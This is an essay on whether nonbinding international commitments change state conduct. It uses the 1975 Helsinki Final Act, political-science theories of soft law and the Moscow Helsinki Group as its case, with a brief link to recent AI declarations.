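# The Helsinki effect: whether nonbinding international commitments change conduct years later, from the 1975 Final Act to the AI declarations

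## What the Helsinki Final Act said and what is claimed for it

The Helsinki Final Act is a political agreement that the leaders of 35 states signed in Helsinki on 1 August 1975. The signatories were the United States, Canada and every European state except Albania and Andorra, so they included the Soviet Union and its communist allies as well as the Western democracies and neutral countries. They promised to respect one another's borders, cooperate in trade and science, and respect human rights, but none of these promises had legal force. By the end of 1991, communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union had dissolved. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues that the human-rights promises helped bring this about, and calls their influence the "Helsinki effect". Other writers think the influence was small or unproven.

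### Why both sides signed

After the Second World War, the Soviet Union controlled the eastern half of Europe. It had annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Poland's border had moved west into former German territory, and Germany soon became two states, one allied with the Soviet Union and the other with the West. No peace treaty with Germany had settled these changes, and Soviet leaders wanted Western governments to accept them as final. On 17 March 1969, seven months after Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia, the Warsaw Pact (the Soviet Union's military alliance) called for a conference on European security.

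Western governments hesitated at first, then asked for something in return. *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE* (Bürgisser and Zala, 2026) traces the bargaining through 104 diplomatic documents from fifteen countries and two international organisations. In 1972 the West German foreign ministry wanted easier contact between ordinary people in East and West to be the visible test of détente, the easing of Cold War tension. Polish officials saw the same proposals as "ideological infiltration". The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained to his Canadian counterpart that Europe was living on a powder keg while others talked "about visits to grandparents".

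The Soviet side gave way on much of this, partly because of how the negotiation worked. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), which opened in Helsinki in July 1973 and then spent almost two years drafting in Geneva, made decisions by consensus. A British ambassador at the preparatory talks estimated that the Soviet delegation could count on regular support from only six other delegations. Moscow also badly wanted the conference to end in a summit of national leaders, and Western governments knew it. As late as May 1975, Britain proposed that it and its European Community partners use the summit's date to press for the last concessions, and most of them agreed.

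The Soviet Union also got less than it had asked for on borders. West Germany could not sign a text that ruled out reunification, so the signatories declared frontiers inviolable in one principle and allowed peaceful changes by agreement in another. West Germany had already accepted the existing borders in treaties with Moscow and Warsaw in 1970.

A compromise of July 1974 explains much of the wording. Moscow wanted governments to carry out the humanitarian provisions subject to national sovereignty and non-interference, while the West wanted them to do so in line with human rights and international obligations. The neutral and non-aligned states proposed including both conditions, which let each side keep its own reading of the text.

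### Three baskets and ten principles

Negotiators sorted their agenda into "baskets", and the sections of the finished document came to be called baskets too. The first, on security, contains the ten principles and a set of measures to make military activity less secretive, such as advance notice of large manoeuvres. The second covers trade, industry, science, technology and the environment. The third, on "humanitarian and other fields", covers divided families, marriages between citizens of different states, travel, information, culture and education. A final part, which some writers count as a fourth basket, provides for later meetings.

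In the first five of the ten principles, the signatories agreed to treat one another as sovereign equals, not to use or threaten force, to regard frontiers as inviolable, to respect each state's territorial integrity, and to settle disputes peacefully. The sixth rules out intervention in another state's internal affairs, and the seventh is about human rights. The last three cover the self-determination of peoples, cooperation among states, and good faith in carrying out obligations under international law.

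The human-rights principle is in the first basket, among the rules on borders and force, rather than in the third with the provisions on divided families. Its language is firmer than most of the third basket, where governments mostly undertook to "encourage" and "facilitate", and agreed to examine foreign journalists' visa requests "in a favourable spirit". A few third-basket provisions are more exact. For example, a government that expels an accredited journalist has to give its reasons.

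In Principle VII of the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), the participating states declared that they "will respect human rights and fundamental freedoms", including freedom of thought, conscience, religion or belief. They also agreed to act in conformity with the United Nations' 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and they affirmed that each individual may "know and act upon his rights and duties". Most of the Act concerns what governments owe one another, but this last clause acknowledged a right of private individuals, and a citizen of a communist state could quote it to an official.

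In Principle VI, which comes immediately before, the same governments promised to refrain from "any intervention, direct or indirect, individual or collective" in matters within another state's domestic jurisdiction. If a Western minister protested about a Soviet writer in a labour camp, the protest could be read as the kind of intervention that Principle VI rules out. On another reading, the Soviet Union had made its treatment of writers a matter of international concern by making promises to 34 other states. The wording of Principle VI somewhat supports the second reading, because the acts it goes on to list are armed intervention, coercion, and help for terrorists or for violent subversion, and a protest is none of these. Economic pressure is harder to defend, because the forbidden coercion includes economic coercion intended to subordinate another state's sovereign rights.

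The drafters did not rank the two principles. All ten principles are "of primary significance", and each is to be interpreted in light of the others. LeBlanc (2002), in a review of Thomas's book, recalls that most people in 1975 expected non-intervention to prevail whenever the two conflicted. They had reason to expect this, because governments had been adopting human-rights documents since 1948 and authoritarian states had kept using non-intervention to deflect complaints.

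### A promise outside the law

A nonbinding commitment is a public promise by states or companies that creates no obligation under international law. Diplomats often call such a promise "politically binding". A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, and the injured party may demand a remedy. When a nonbinding commitment is broken, the injured party can complain, embarrass the offender or withhold some favour, but it has no legal claim.

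The signatories left little doubt that the Final Act was not legally binding. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties with the United Nations, and a state cannot invoke an unregistered treaty before any UN body, including the International Court of Justice. The Act's final page describes the text as "not eligible for registration under Article 102". Before leaving for the summit, President Gerald Ford told Americans that the provisions were political and moral commitments, not legal ones. The Ford Library Museum holds the speech.

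The Act was still more than a speech, because 35 governments agreed on its wording after long argument and each made its commitments to all the others. A leader who makes a speech chooses the words alone, addresses nobody in particular and may say something different next year. As Bürgisser and Zala put it, the states had not agreed on what détente meant, but they had agreed on texts that others could later hold them to.

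Two other clauses helped make the promise useful later. Each signatory undertook to publish the Act at home and "make it known as widely as possible". The Soviet government had therefore promised to circulate Principle VII to its own citizens, and a person found with a copy could point this out. The signatories also agreed to meet again, first at Belgrade in 1977, for a "thorough exchange of views" on how far each had carried out the Act. The Belgrade meeting would then arrange others. The Act provides for no inspectors, court or penalties. Moscow had originally wanted a permanent European body and the West had been wary, but by late 1974 Western delegations were keener on follow-up than Moscow was.

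In Principle VII the signatories also promised to fulfil human-rights obligations that already bound them, and named the International Covenants on Human Rights, two UN treaties. The Soviet Union had ratified both in 1973, and they came into force in 1976, so dissidents would soon have had a legal text to quote even without Helsinki. This complicates any claim that the Final Act caused later changes. The Final Act could still add publicity, a Western audience with a stake in the promise, and a date for the next meeting.

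### What people expected in 1975

Few of those involved thought they had made history. In the last weeks at Geneva a young British delegate, Roy Reeve, circulated a parody, the "Ultimate Act", in which the participating states wanted the world to understand that "they are not committed to anything". Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had told Ford a year earlier that the United States "never wanted" the conference and that its document was "meaningless".

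Many Americans thought the Act worse than meaningless. *Jerry, Don't Go* (Snyder, 2010) takes its title from a *Wall Street Journal* editorial of 23 July 1975 that implored Ford to stay at home. In a sample of letters to the White House, 558 opposed the agreement and 32 supported it. Ronald Reagan, then preparing to challenge Ford for the Republican nomination, said that the trip put an American "stamp of approval on Russia's enslavement of the captive nations". The Democratic senator Henry Jackson called the Act one-sided. George Ball, a senior diplomat under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, called it a defeat for the West, and the exiled Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn called it a "betrayal of Eastern Europe". The critics made much the same complaint, that Moscow would benefit at once from a summit that seemed to endorse its empire, while the West would wait years to learn whether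 the Soviet promises meant anything.

Some of this criticism rested on a mistake. Snyder points out that many critics believed the Act formally recognised the Soviet annexation of the Baltic states. It did not, and Ford said so to Baltic and East European community leaders at the White House. The administration then undermined this reassurance when Ford, after Kissinger objected, dropped a sentence reaffirming the nonrecognition policy from his remarks at the departure ceremony. Reporters who already had the script noticed. Russell (1976), in *The Helsinki Declaration*, adds that the North American press had barely discussed the conference beforehand, so the public was more or less unprepared for the largest gathering of European leaders since 1815.

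Still, some people in 1975 expected the Act to be useful later, and accounts that treat its influence as wholly unforeseen exaggerate. The *Los Angeles Times* reported in July 1975 that some observers valued the declaration as a code of conduct that the Soviet Union could not ignore "without being called to account". The documents that Bürgisser and Zala collect contain the same idea. West Germany's foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told the cabinet that month that the humanitarian provisions fell short of what Bonn had wanted but set a standard against which others could measure states. The head of the Canadian delegation argued that Soviet leaders had invested too much in the text to pretend later that it did not exist. Ford told the summit that history would judge the conference "not by the promises we make, but by the promises we keep". They expected the Act to be useful in arguments,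 but none of them predicted the fall of communism.

### Thomas's thesis

Thomas (2001) makes the boldest case for the Act in *The Helsinki Effect*, arguing that the Act's human-rights norms (shared standards of proper conduct) contributed directly to the end of communist rule. Thomas argues that the Act changed what East and West talked about and gave scattered opponents of the communist parties a common platform, which weakened one-party rule and contributed significantly to the largely peaceful revolutions of 1989. Thomas does not deny that there were other causes. The book argues against realism, the school of international relations that explains what states do by power and material interest. In Thomas's view, realists neither foresaw these events nor explained them afterwards.

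The last part of Thomas's book covers the effects in three chapters: mobilisation, as human-rights movements grew; backlash, as governments repressed them; and socialisation, as the norms contributed to the dismantling of communist rule. Repression alone therefore does not refute the thesis, because Thomas includes it among the effects. But since the theory is compatible with both harsher and milder policing, it helps to split it into claims that could each be proved wrong separately.

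The weakest claim, the *mobilisation claim*, is that the text helped dissidents to organise and be heard. This could be true even if every one of them had ended up in prison and nothing had changed. The dissidents' own papers provide direct evidence about it.

The *restraint claim* goes further, holding that the text gave governments more to lose from repression and changed what they did. Dissidents' papers cannot establish this, because dissidents did not know why the police left someone alone. The evidence has to come from the officials' side and show that they held back because of Helsinki and not, say, because they wanted Western loans.

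The strongest claim, the *collapse claim*, is that the text contributed materially to the end of communist rule. Competing explanations include failing economies, the decisions of the last Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and popular movements that had causes of their own.

Writers often move from one claim to the next without separating them. Kai Hebel, in Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act* (2025), goes within a few lines from dissidents who compiled dossiers of abuses to the corrosion of the Soviet empire. Edward Lucas, a critic of such accounts at the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), separates the claims. He grants that dissident movements gained new impetus in the late 1970s, and that Helsinki "probably contributed something" to the eventual collapse. But the police then crushed most of those movements, and Lucas thinks economic, political and moral weakness destroyed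 the system. Someone who holds this view can fully accept the mobilisation claim, doubt the restraint claim and give Helsinki very little credit for the collapse. Bürgisser and Zala, whose edition celebrates the conference, say only that it "may well have contributed".

### From 1975 to 1991

The order of events shows how long the delay was and how badly the dissidents fared during it, but it does not settle the dispute.

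- August 1975: 35 states signed the Final Act.
- May 1976: Soviet dissidents founded the first monitoring group, in Moscow.
- January 1977: Western newspapers published Charter 77, a manifesto by Czechoslovak dissidents. It accused the government of ignoring what it had promised at Helsinki, as Eurozine's *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life* (2025) recalls, and a wave of repression followed.
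- 1977: The Helsinki Commission's *Implementation of the Final Act*, a US review two years on, judged progress "inadequate" and communist compliance "largely cosmetic". The first follow-up meeting opened in Belgrade that October.
- 1980–1983: A second follow-up meeting sat in Madrid. In Poland the independent trade union Solidarity became a mass movement, until the government imposed martial law in December 1981.
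- 1984: Almost every notable dissident was by now in prison or exile, according to Lucas.
- March 1985: Gorbachev became leader of the Soviet Union.
- January 1989: A third follow-up meeting, in Vienna, ended after more than two years.
- June to December 1989: Solidarity won the Polish elections, the Berlin Wall opened, and Václav Havel, a founder of Charter 77, became president of Czechoslovakia. Blanton, in *The End of the Cold War*, notes that only Romania's revolution turned violent.
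- 1990: The CSCE states adopted new documents at Copenhagen and Paris, with explicit commitments to democracy.
- 1991: They held a human-rights meeting in Moscow in the autumn. In December the Soviet Union dissolved.

Since 2023 governments and companies have signed a series of nonbinding declarations on artificial intelligence, most of them at international summits. The signatories are racing to build the technology they have made public promises about, and, as at Helsinki, no international court can enforce those promises. The question is whether people who took no part in the negotiations could use the promises in a similar way, years later, to change what governments and companies do.

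## How a promise without legal force could change behaviour

A government will not be taken to court for breaking a nonbinding promise. If the promise still changes what the government does, somebody must have made breaking it damaging or embarrassing. Political scientists have proposed several ways this could happen, though others think it rarely does. Much of this theory comes from studies of trade, arms control and the European Union, so some parts fit the Final Act better than others.

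### Why governments choose a nonbinding form

International lawyers call binding agreements hard law and nonbinding ones soft law, though there are many degrees in between. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise, legally binding obligations that a third party, such as a court, has authority to apply. Softer agreements relax one or more of these features. The Final Act relaxes all three, though some of its clauses are fairly precise.

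Governments often prefer nonbinding agreements. Abbott and Snidal explain that such agreements are easier to negotiate, intrude less on sovereignty, leave room to adjust when the outcome is uncertain, and help states with different aims to compromise. These advantages suited the Helsinki conference, which brought together two hostile alliances and several neutral and non-aligned states. Legal force might not have added much, since the Soviet Union went on imprisoning its critics after it ratified the two binding human-rights covenants.

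Governments give up credibility when they choose an informal agreement over a treaty. In *Why are some international agreements informal?*, Lipson (1991) argues that a state that signs a treaty stakes its reputation on keeping it, and that governments often choose informal agreements to avoid so visible a pledge. They also avoid a fight over ratification, can act quickly and quietly, and can more easily change or abandon the agreement. Informal agreements can still matter a great deal, since one ended the Cuban missile crisis.

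The Final Act fits Lipson's account only in part. Ford did not need the Senate's consent, but the agreement was neither quick nor quiet. It took two years to draft, national leaders signed it at a summit, and they promised to publish the text at home. The signatories avoided a legal obligation but still made a very visible pledge, so if visibility is what puts a reputation at risk, they risked some of theirs.

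The legal scholar Andrew Guzman finds it puzzling that states so often choose soft law or leave out monitoring, because these choices make promises between states even harder to believe than they already are. Guzman and Meyer offer one answer in *International Soft Law*. Hard law deters more breaches through heavier sanctions, but sanctions between states usually leave the parties worse off overall. Governments that expect some breaches may therefore prefer an agreement under which a breach does less damage. These explanations are plausible but need more testing. Koremenos (2014) knew of no systematic test of Lipson's ideas about informality, or of similar ones from the political scientists George Downs and David Rocke.

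A nonbinding text can also affect related binding ones. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, treat the two as possible alternatives, complements or antagonists. Governments might use a declaration as a step towards a treaty, or to delay one.

### Five mechanisms

**A text to rally around.** People who oppose a government often want different things, and none of them knows how many others would join a protest. A lone protester will probably go to prison, but one in a crowd of a hundred thousand may not. A published text gives them a set of demands that everyone can find and nobody has to negotiate. Game theorists call this a focal point, an option that people settle on because each expects the others to do the same. Guzman and Meyer use the idea to explain agreements between states, and rank it the least significant of their four explanations. It may matter more among dissidents,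 who must first find one another. Their own government's signature also helps, because officials cannot easily call the text subversive.

Thomas made this argument before the 2001 book, in the 1999 chapter *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe*. In countries where the ruling party had long monopolised public life, Thomas argues, the Final Act encouraged independent groups to form and gave them a justification for working with sympathisers in the West. Thomas adds that the effect was not equally deep or lasting in every country. By itself, this mechanism supports only the mobilisation claim.

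**Allies abroad.** When a government ignores a local group, the group can seek help abroad. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink described this route, which became known as the boomerang, in *Activists beyond Borders* (1998). E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar* describes how blocked local activists ask international organisations for help. Those organisations rally foreign governments or international bodies, which then press whoever is blocking the activists.

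The local group supplies information to allies who have influence, so the route fails if the information cannot get out of the country or if nobody with influence cares. A signed promise helps at the last step, when a foreign minister raises a prisoner's case, because the minister can cite the other government's own commitment.

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Sikkink turned the boomerang into a longer process, the "spiral model", in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), the volume that contains Thomas's chapter. It has five phases:

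1. The government represses its opponents, and news of this reaches a network abroad.
2. The government denies the charge and calls the criticism interference.
3. As pressure continues, it makes tactical concessions that it thinks are cheap, such as freeing a few well-known prisoners. These give domestic groups more room to organise.
4. It accepts the norm officially, in its laws and treaties, and argues about whether it has broken the norm rather than whether the norm applies.
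5. It complies as a matter of routine.

A government can get stuck at any phase, and it can respond to the third by crushing the groups that its concessions helped. The communist states also went through the phases out of order. They accepted human rights on paper in the early and middle 1970s, before most of the repression that dissidents would protest under the Final Act, and the argument started from that official acceptance.

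**Being held to one's words.** A government's past statements can also limit what it can say now. Schimmelfennig (2001), in *The Community Trap*, calls this rhetorical entrapment and uses it to explain why the European Union (EU) agreed in the 1990s to admit the new democracies of Central and Eastern Europe, although most member governments were reluctant. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland stood to lose subsidies, and France feared that Germany would gain influence. The applicants had little to bargain with. The EU accounted for roughly 40 to 65 per cent of most applicants' trade, while they accounted for no more than about 5 per cent of its members' external trade. As their weak position would suggest, they at first got only association agreements, the earliest concluded in 1991, that did not promise membership. But in June 1993 the member governments agreed that the associated countries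 would join, and in March 1998 they opened detailed negotiations with five of them.

Schimmelfennig argues that Western leaders had spent decades declaring their community open to all of free Europe. During the Cold War this required no sacrifice from them. After the Iron Curtain fell, the applicants and their supporters inside the EU quoted the declarations back at them. Havel, by then Czech president, told the European Parliament in 1994 that the alternative to enlargement was a return to a European order based on violence. In Schimmelfennig's account, a government that openly opposed enlargement would have damaged its credibility as a member of the community, so opponents stopped objecting without changing their view of their own interests.

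Governments in this position can still play the norm down, reinterpret it, say that it does not apply, or cite a competing one. The Final Act itself contained a competing norm in Principle VI, on non-intervention. Schimmelfennig thinks these tactics become harder when the text is clear and consistent, and when others can compare a government's current statements with its earlier ones.

The mechanism would not obviously work on the Soviet Union. Schimmelfennig assumes a community whose members share its values to some extent and care about their standing in it. France and Spain belonged to such a community. Soviet leaders wanted Western recognition, but that did not mean they shared Western ideas about free speech.

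Later studies describe different outcomes. Bower's *Entrapping Gulliver*, which follows American landmine policy over 25 years, shows how campaigners drew successive administrations into an argument about the harm that mines do. Officials gradually accepted much of the campaigners' description of the problem and looked for alternative technologies, although the United States never joined the treaty banning mines. Scherzinger's *'Acting under Chapter 7'* (2022), a study of how the UN Security Council authorised force between 1995 and 2017, describes an opposite process called rhetorical hollowing, in which governments appeal to norms without effect. A human-rights clause that every government recites and few observe might have as little effect.

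Through **linkage**, another state can make trade, credit or arms control depend on whether a government keeps its promise. This works even if the government feels no shame and the other state has mixed motives. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, count linkage as a form of enforcement and give American dealings with the Soviet Union in the Kissinger years as an example. They suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised, with no international body in charge.

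A state that uses linkage has to give up the trade or put the arms talks at risk. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whose work Downs and colleagues criticise, write that sanctions succeed more often against weak or economically vulnerable countries, and that only major powers can impose them alone. If so, linkage should have worked better on the smaller, indebted members of the Soviet bloc than on Moscow.

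Most political promises drop out of the news within weeks, but scheduled review meetings keep them under discussion. Each review gives monitoring groups a deadline for their reports, makes diplomats prepare answers, and lets a government that did nothing at one meeting try again at the next. Chayes and Chayes would expect such talks to help in themselves. They belong to what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, which holds that states mostly keep their agreements and that failures usually come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances. Its remedy is consultation, in which "persuasion and argument are the principal motors".

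This describes a consulate that is slow with visas reasonably well, but it poorly describes security police who arrest people for publishing a newsletter, because those arrests are deliberate policy. When a breach is deliberate, review meetings probably matter mostly as occasions for the other mechanisms, since delegations can use them to quote dissidents' reports and attach conditions to the next agreement.

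### Reasons to doubt all of this

A sceptic can argue that the promise was cheap talk, the game theory term for a message that requires no sacrifice to send and does not commit the sender to anything. A government that intends to jail its critics can sign Principle VII as easily as one that does not, so other people can learn very little from the signature about what the government will do. Kissinger came close to this view when he privately called the document "meaningless".

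Even when a government keeps its promise, the promise may have had no effect, because states tend to sign up to things they were going to do anyway. Downs and colleagues illustrate this selection effect with a story about a school board member who favours cutting music budgets. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, where orchestras have lost three-quarters of their rehearsals, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have probably switched to easier pieces.

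States choose which agreements to join, so a high rate of compliance may only mean that they avoided anything difficult. Downs and colleagues therefore ask how "deep" an agreement is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Many well-kept agreements turn out to be shallow. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at roughly their existing number. The next one, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 per cent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying gases under the Montreal Protocol came before governments had ratified it.

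They argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, and illustrate this with a model of two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Each would like to raise its own tariffs while the other keeps them low. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent will hold if each country is ready to answer cheating with two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the retaliation has to last longer. Even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent. To be deterred, a country must expect to lose at least as much from the punishment as it would gain by cheating, but the punishment need not match the harm done to the other side.

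The exact percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but trade policy has followed the same pattern. Until the 1990s, world trade rules let a country that lost a dispute veto the ruling. When governments agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers that decade, they also removed the veto and made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected.

Downs and colleagues also doubt that exposure does much on its own. They cite Fred Iklé's 1961 article "After Detection—What?" and agree that the importance of discovering a breach depends on how others react. Under the Washington naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan built a cruiser 20 per cent over its announced size. American officials knew or suspected some of what Japan was doing, but domestic politics kept them from responding. Monitoring groups could face the same problem if they documented every arrest but no government acted.

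Three arms treaties from the end of the Cold War are awkward cases for this theory because they made deep cuts without providing for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the cuts look deep only by comparison with a Soviet political system that soon ceased to exist. This is a fair reply, and a similar objection applies to the restraint claim. If Soviet politics was changing for other reasons, the police might have become milder in the late 1980s without the Final Act.

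The selection effect does not explain the signing very well. Principle VII was a deep promise, meaning that the Soviet government would have had to behave very differently to keep it. Downs and colleagues would expect widespread violations of a deep promise without enforcement, and that is largely what happened in the first years. Selection is a more serious worry later, because the governments that finally kept the promise may already have wanted reform.

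### A worked example

Much of this disagreement is about three quantities: what a government gains by breaking a promise (G), the chance that somebody documents and publicises the breach (p), and what the government then loses (L). A purely self-interested government breaks the promise when G is greater than p × L. The figures in this table are invented and the units are arbitrary.

| Situation | G | p | L | p × L | What the government does |
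|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors are active, little at stake abroad | 10 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | Breaks the promise |
| Monitors are active, government needs foreign credit | 10 | 0.5 | 30 | 15 | Keeps it |
| Government needs credit, but there are no monitors | 10 | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | Breaks it |
| Every breach becomes public, little at stake abroad | 10 | 1 | 8 | 8 | Breaks it |
| Monitors are active, little at stake abroad, repression has become less useful | 3 | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | Keeps it |

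The first two rows show how an effect could be delayed. The text and the monitors' work are the same in both, and the monitors would seem to have failed for as long as the conditions in the first row lasted. When the government runs short of money, L rises from 8 to 30, and the government starts to keep a promise it may have made many years earlier. This could also explain why it signed. At the time it expected p and L to stay low, and it was wrong about at least one of them.

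Neither monitors nor linkage is enough alone. When L is 8, the government breaks the promise even if every breach becomes public. When L is 30, it keeps the promise only if p is more than one-third, and without monitors p is only 0.1. Because the expected loss is p times L, increasing either one has a larger effect when the other is high. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 adds 3.2 to the expected loss when L is 8, and 12 when L is 30.

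The text has no symbol of its own because it works through the other quantities. It defines what counts as a breach, which makes breaches easier to document, and it gives foreign governments a reason to attach conditions. If nobody documents breaches or attaches conditions, a signed text leaves p and L about where they were. Among the mechanisms, rallying and the boomerang mostly raise p, linkage and entrapment raise L, and a review meeting can raise both for a few months.

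L has to be the difference between what happens to a government if it breaks its promise and what happens if it keeps it. If Western banks lend to a government regardless of how it treats dissidents, credit adds nothing to L, even if the government is desperate for the money. The same is true if the banks refuse to lend no matter what it does.

In the last row, the government now needs repression less, perhaps because a new leader has different aims, so G has fallen from 10 to 3. Monitors and creditors have changed nothing. An outside observer would see the same thing as in the second row, a government that once broke its promise and now keeps it. If G falls to zero or below, the sceptics are right, because the government would behave well without any promise.

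### What the example leaves out

Some officials may come to believe in the promise. The inequality doesn't capture this well, although one could treat it as a fall in G, since an official who thinks repression is wrong gains less from it. The last phase of the spiral model depends on something like this change in belief, but entrapment does not. We can distinguish the two once the pressure ends, when a government that held back only because of p × L should return to its earlier conduct and one that came to believe in the promise should not.

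Backlash is a more serious omission. The example treats p as fixed, but a government can lower p by arresting the people who document its breaches, and it gains more from arresting them the better they are at that work. A text that brings dissidents together also makes them easier to find. A promise could therefore increase repression in the short run, a possibility Thomas's theory allows for.

Different parts of a government will also estimate G and L differently. The foreign ministry may worry about the next review meeting while the security police worry about the next demonstration. A ruling party that thinks free speech would end its rule may estimate G to be so high that no realistic loan or trade deal could outweigh it.

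### What one should find if each theory is right

These theories predict different things, and historians can look for many of them in archives, dissidents' papers and records of arrests and emigration.

| Theory | What one should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A text to rally around | Groups with little else in common form after publication and quote the same clauses | Groups form at the same rate as before, or rely just as much on other texts |
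| Allies abroad | A report can be traced from a local group to a foreign ministry and back as a demand on the government | Prisoners known abroad fare no better than unknown ones |
| Entrapment | Officials stop saying that the norm does not apply, and opponents of concessions go quiet | Officials keep answering "non-interference" and lose nothing by it |
| Linkage | Concessions cluster around loans, trade decisions and arms talks, and officials give these as the reason | Concessions are as common where the government wants nothing from abroad |
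| Review meetings | Prisoner releases and exit visas increase before a meeting | Conduct does not vary with the calendar |
| Cheap talk | Conduct stays the same after signing, and private papers barely mention the promise | Officials go to trouble or expense to avoid a breach |
| Selection effect | Conduct was already improving before signing, and similar states that did not sign improve as much | Signatories depart from their earlier trend and similar non-signatories do not |

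Entrapment is especially hard to confirm because its main effect is silence. Schimmelfennig admits that the best sign of it is often the absence of certain statements, but officials may also say nothing because they never thought about the matter. Minutes of private meetings are better evidence than public speeches, since an opponent who has stopped objecting in public may still object in private.

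The long delay also makes the theory hard to test. If an effect may take five years or fifteen, any improvement after a promise can seem to confirm the theory, and no period of failure can refute it. Anyone arguing for a delayed effect therefore has to identify what changed in the meantime, whether the monitoring, the government's need for something from abroad or the value it placed on repression, and show that this change came before the improvement in conduct. If only the value placed on repression changed, the promise may not have contributed to the improvement.

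## Evidence from the dissidents who used the text

In August 1975 Soviet newspapers printed the Final Act in full, as Soviet leaders had promised at Helsinki. Until then the government had published its human-rights agreements only in special editions that few people saw. Ludmilla Alexeyeva, in *The Human Rights Movement During Detente*, recalls that readers were stunned to learn of their government's human-rights obligations, and that some began citing the Act to officials who had refused them something they badly needed. Alexeyeva belonged to the small Soviet human-rights movement. Most of its more experienced members, however, thought the Act was a step backwards from the Universal Declaration and the two UN covenants.

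The physicist Yuri Orlov had appealed to Soviet leaders in 1956 and again in 1973, and lost a job each time. Other activists had written repeatedly to the United Nations and received no answer. The Final Act gave Orlov 34 other governments to write to, all of which had signed it alongside the Soviet Union. Because the Act treated respect for human rights as part of keeping the peace, Orlov thought those governments could ask about Soviet prisoners without meddling in internal affairs, and might mediate between the Soviet government and its citizens.

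### The Moscow Helsinki Group

Orlov announced the first monitoring group on 12 May 1976, at a press conference that the physicist and Nobel peace laureate Andrei Sakharov had called. The eleven people who signed the founding declaration came from several parts of the opposition. Pyotr Grigorenko was a former Soviet general. Alexander Ginzburg distributed money from abroad to political prisoners. Vitaly Rubin and Anatoly Shcharansky campaigned for Jews who wanted to emigrate to Israel, and Anatoly Marchenko signed from exile in eastern Siberia. The founders gave out their addresses as well as their names, according to the Helsinki Commission's *A Thematic Survey of the Documents of the Moscow Helsinki Group* (1981).

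*A Chronicle of Current Events*, the movement's underground bulletin, printed the group's declaration in *Moscow Helsinki Group* (1976). The group planned to accept written complaints from Soviet citizens about breaches of the Final Act they had suffered themselves, keep the signed originals, and send short versions to the heads of all the signatory states and to the public. It would also collect other information and judge how reliable it was. For the gravest cases, such as forced psychiatric treatment or the removal of children from religious parents, it planned to ask for international commissions to investigate on the spot. Members hoped that delegates would consider their material at the follow-up meetings. Reddaway reported in *Russians still block mail, telephones* that by August the findings were going to the signatories' embassies in Moscow.

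The first case concerned Mustafa Dzhemilev, a Crimean Tatar activist whom a Soviet court had just sentenced. The group had to address Principle VI, on non-intervention. Its members read the political declaration almost as lawyers read a statute, arguing that the principle protected the laws and customs of sovereign states and that a rigged trial was neither.

Three days after the press conference the KGB, the Soviet security police, detained Orlov in the street and read him a formal warning. The official news agency, TASS, told foreign readers that Orlov was casting doubt on Soviet efforts "to implement strictly the international obligations" the country had assumed. TASS was claiming that the Soviet Union kept its word, when it could have replied that human rights were nobody else's business. Theories of rhetorical entrapment predict this kind of answer, although the government risked little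 by issuing a press notice for foreigners.

The group received complaints from people who had never dealt with Moscow intellectuals. Ivan Kareysha, a farmer from a Belarusian village, came because a collective farm had expelled him for complaining about local officials. Baptists reported on parents who had lost their children for teaching them religion. The group publicised these reports, and foreign radio stations then broadcast the story back into the Soviet Union. Pentecostal and Adventist congregations sent representatives, then set up their own systems for recording abuses.

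Alexeyeva counted 26 documents that the Moscow Helsinki Group prepared for the Belgrade meeting and 138 for Madrid. The KGB arrested Orlov and Ginzburg in February 1977, with the party leadership's prior approval, and Shcharansky in March. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp and five in exile. Others took their places, but by the end of 1981 only three members in the Soviet Union were still free. One of them, the lawyer Sofia Kalistratova, was 75 and faced charges of her own. *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (Snyder, 2009) cites the group's Document 195, of 6 September 1982, in which the members announced that they had to stop.

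Protest letters give a rough measure of how far the group had brought people together. In a large petition campaign in 1968, 70 per cent of the signers lived in Moscow. Most were liberal intellectuals, and threats to their jobs silenced them. The letters against the arrests of 1977 and 1978 drew a similar number of signatures, but only 27 per cent came from Muscovites. Alexeyeva thinks most of the other signers were veterans of religious, national or human-rights movements, so the group seems to have connected existing movements more than it recruited newcomers.

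Alexeyeva helped found the group and had reason to think well of it. But a newspaper reporter also observed in May 1977 that, for the first time, a committee had brought together would-be emigrants, religious dissenters and democrats around Soviet violations of an international agreement (*Soviets stifle groups checking pact*, Papers Past).

An offshoot of the group, the Working Commission to Investigate the Use of Psychiatry for Political Purposes, got more tangible results. It formed in January 1977 and documented the cases of dissenters in mental hospitals. Alexeyeva credits it with freeing several of them, and psychiatrists at a world congress in Honolulu accepted its evidence and condemned the Soviet Union. It is hard to trace much of this to the Final Act. Alexeyeva attributes the success to twenty years of earlier campaigning and to support from the Western public, and the psychiatrists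 at Honolulu were not parties to the Act. The KGB arrested the commission's last active member in February 1981.

### Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia

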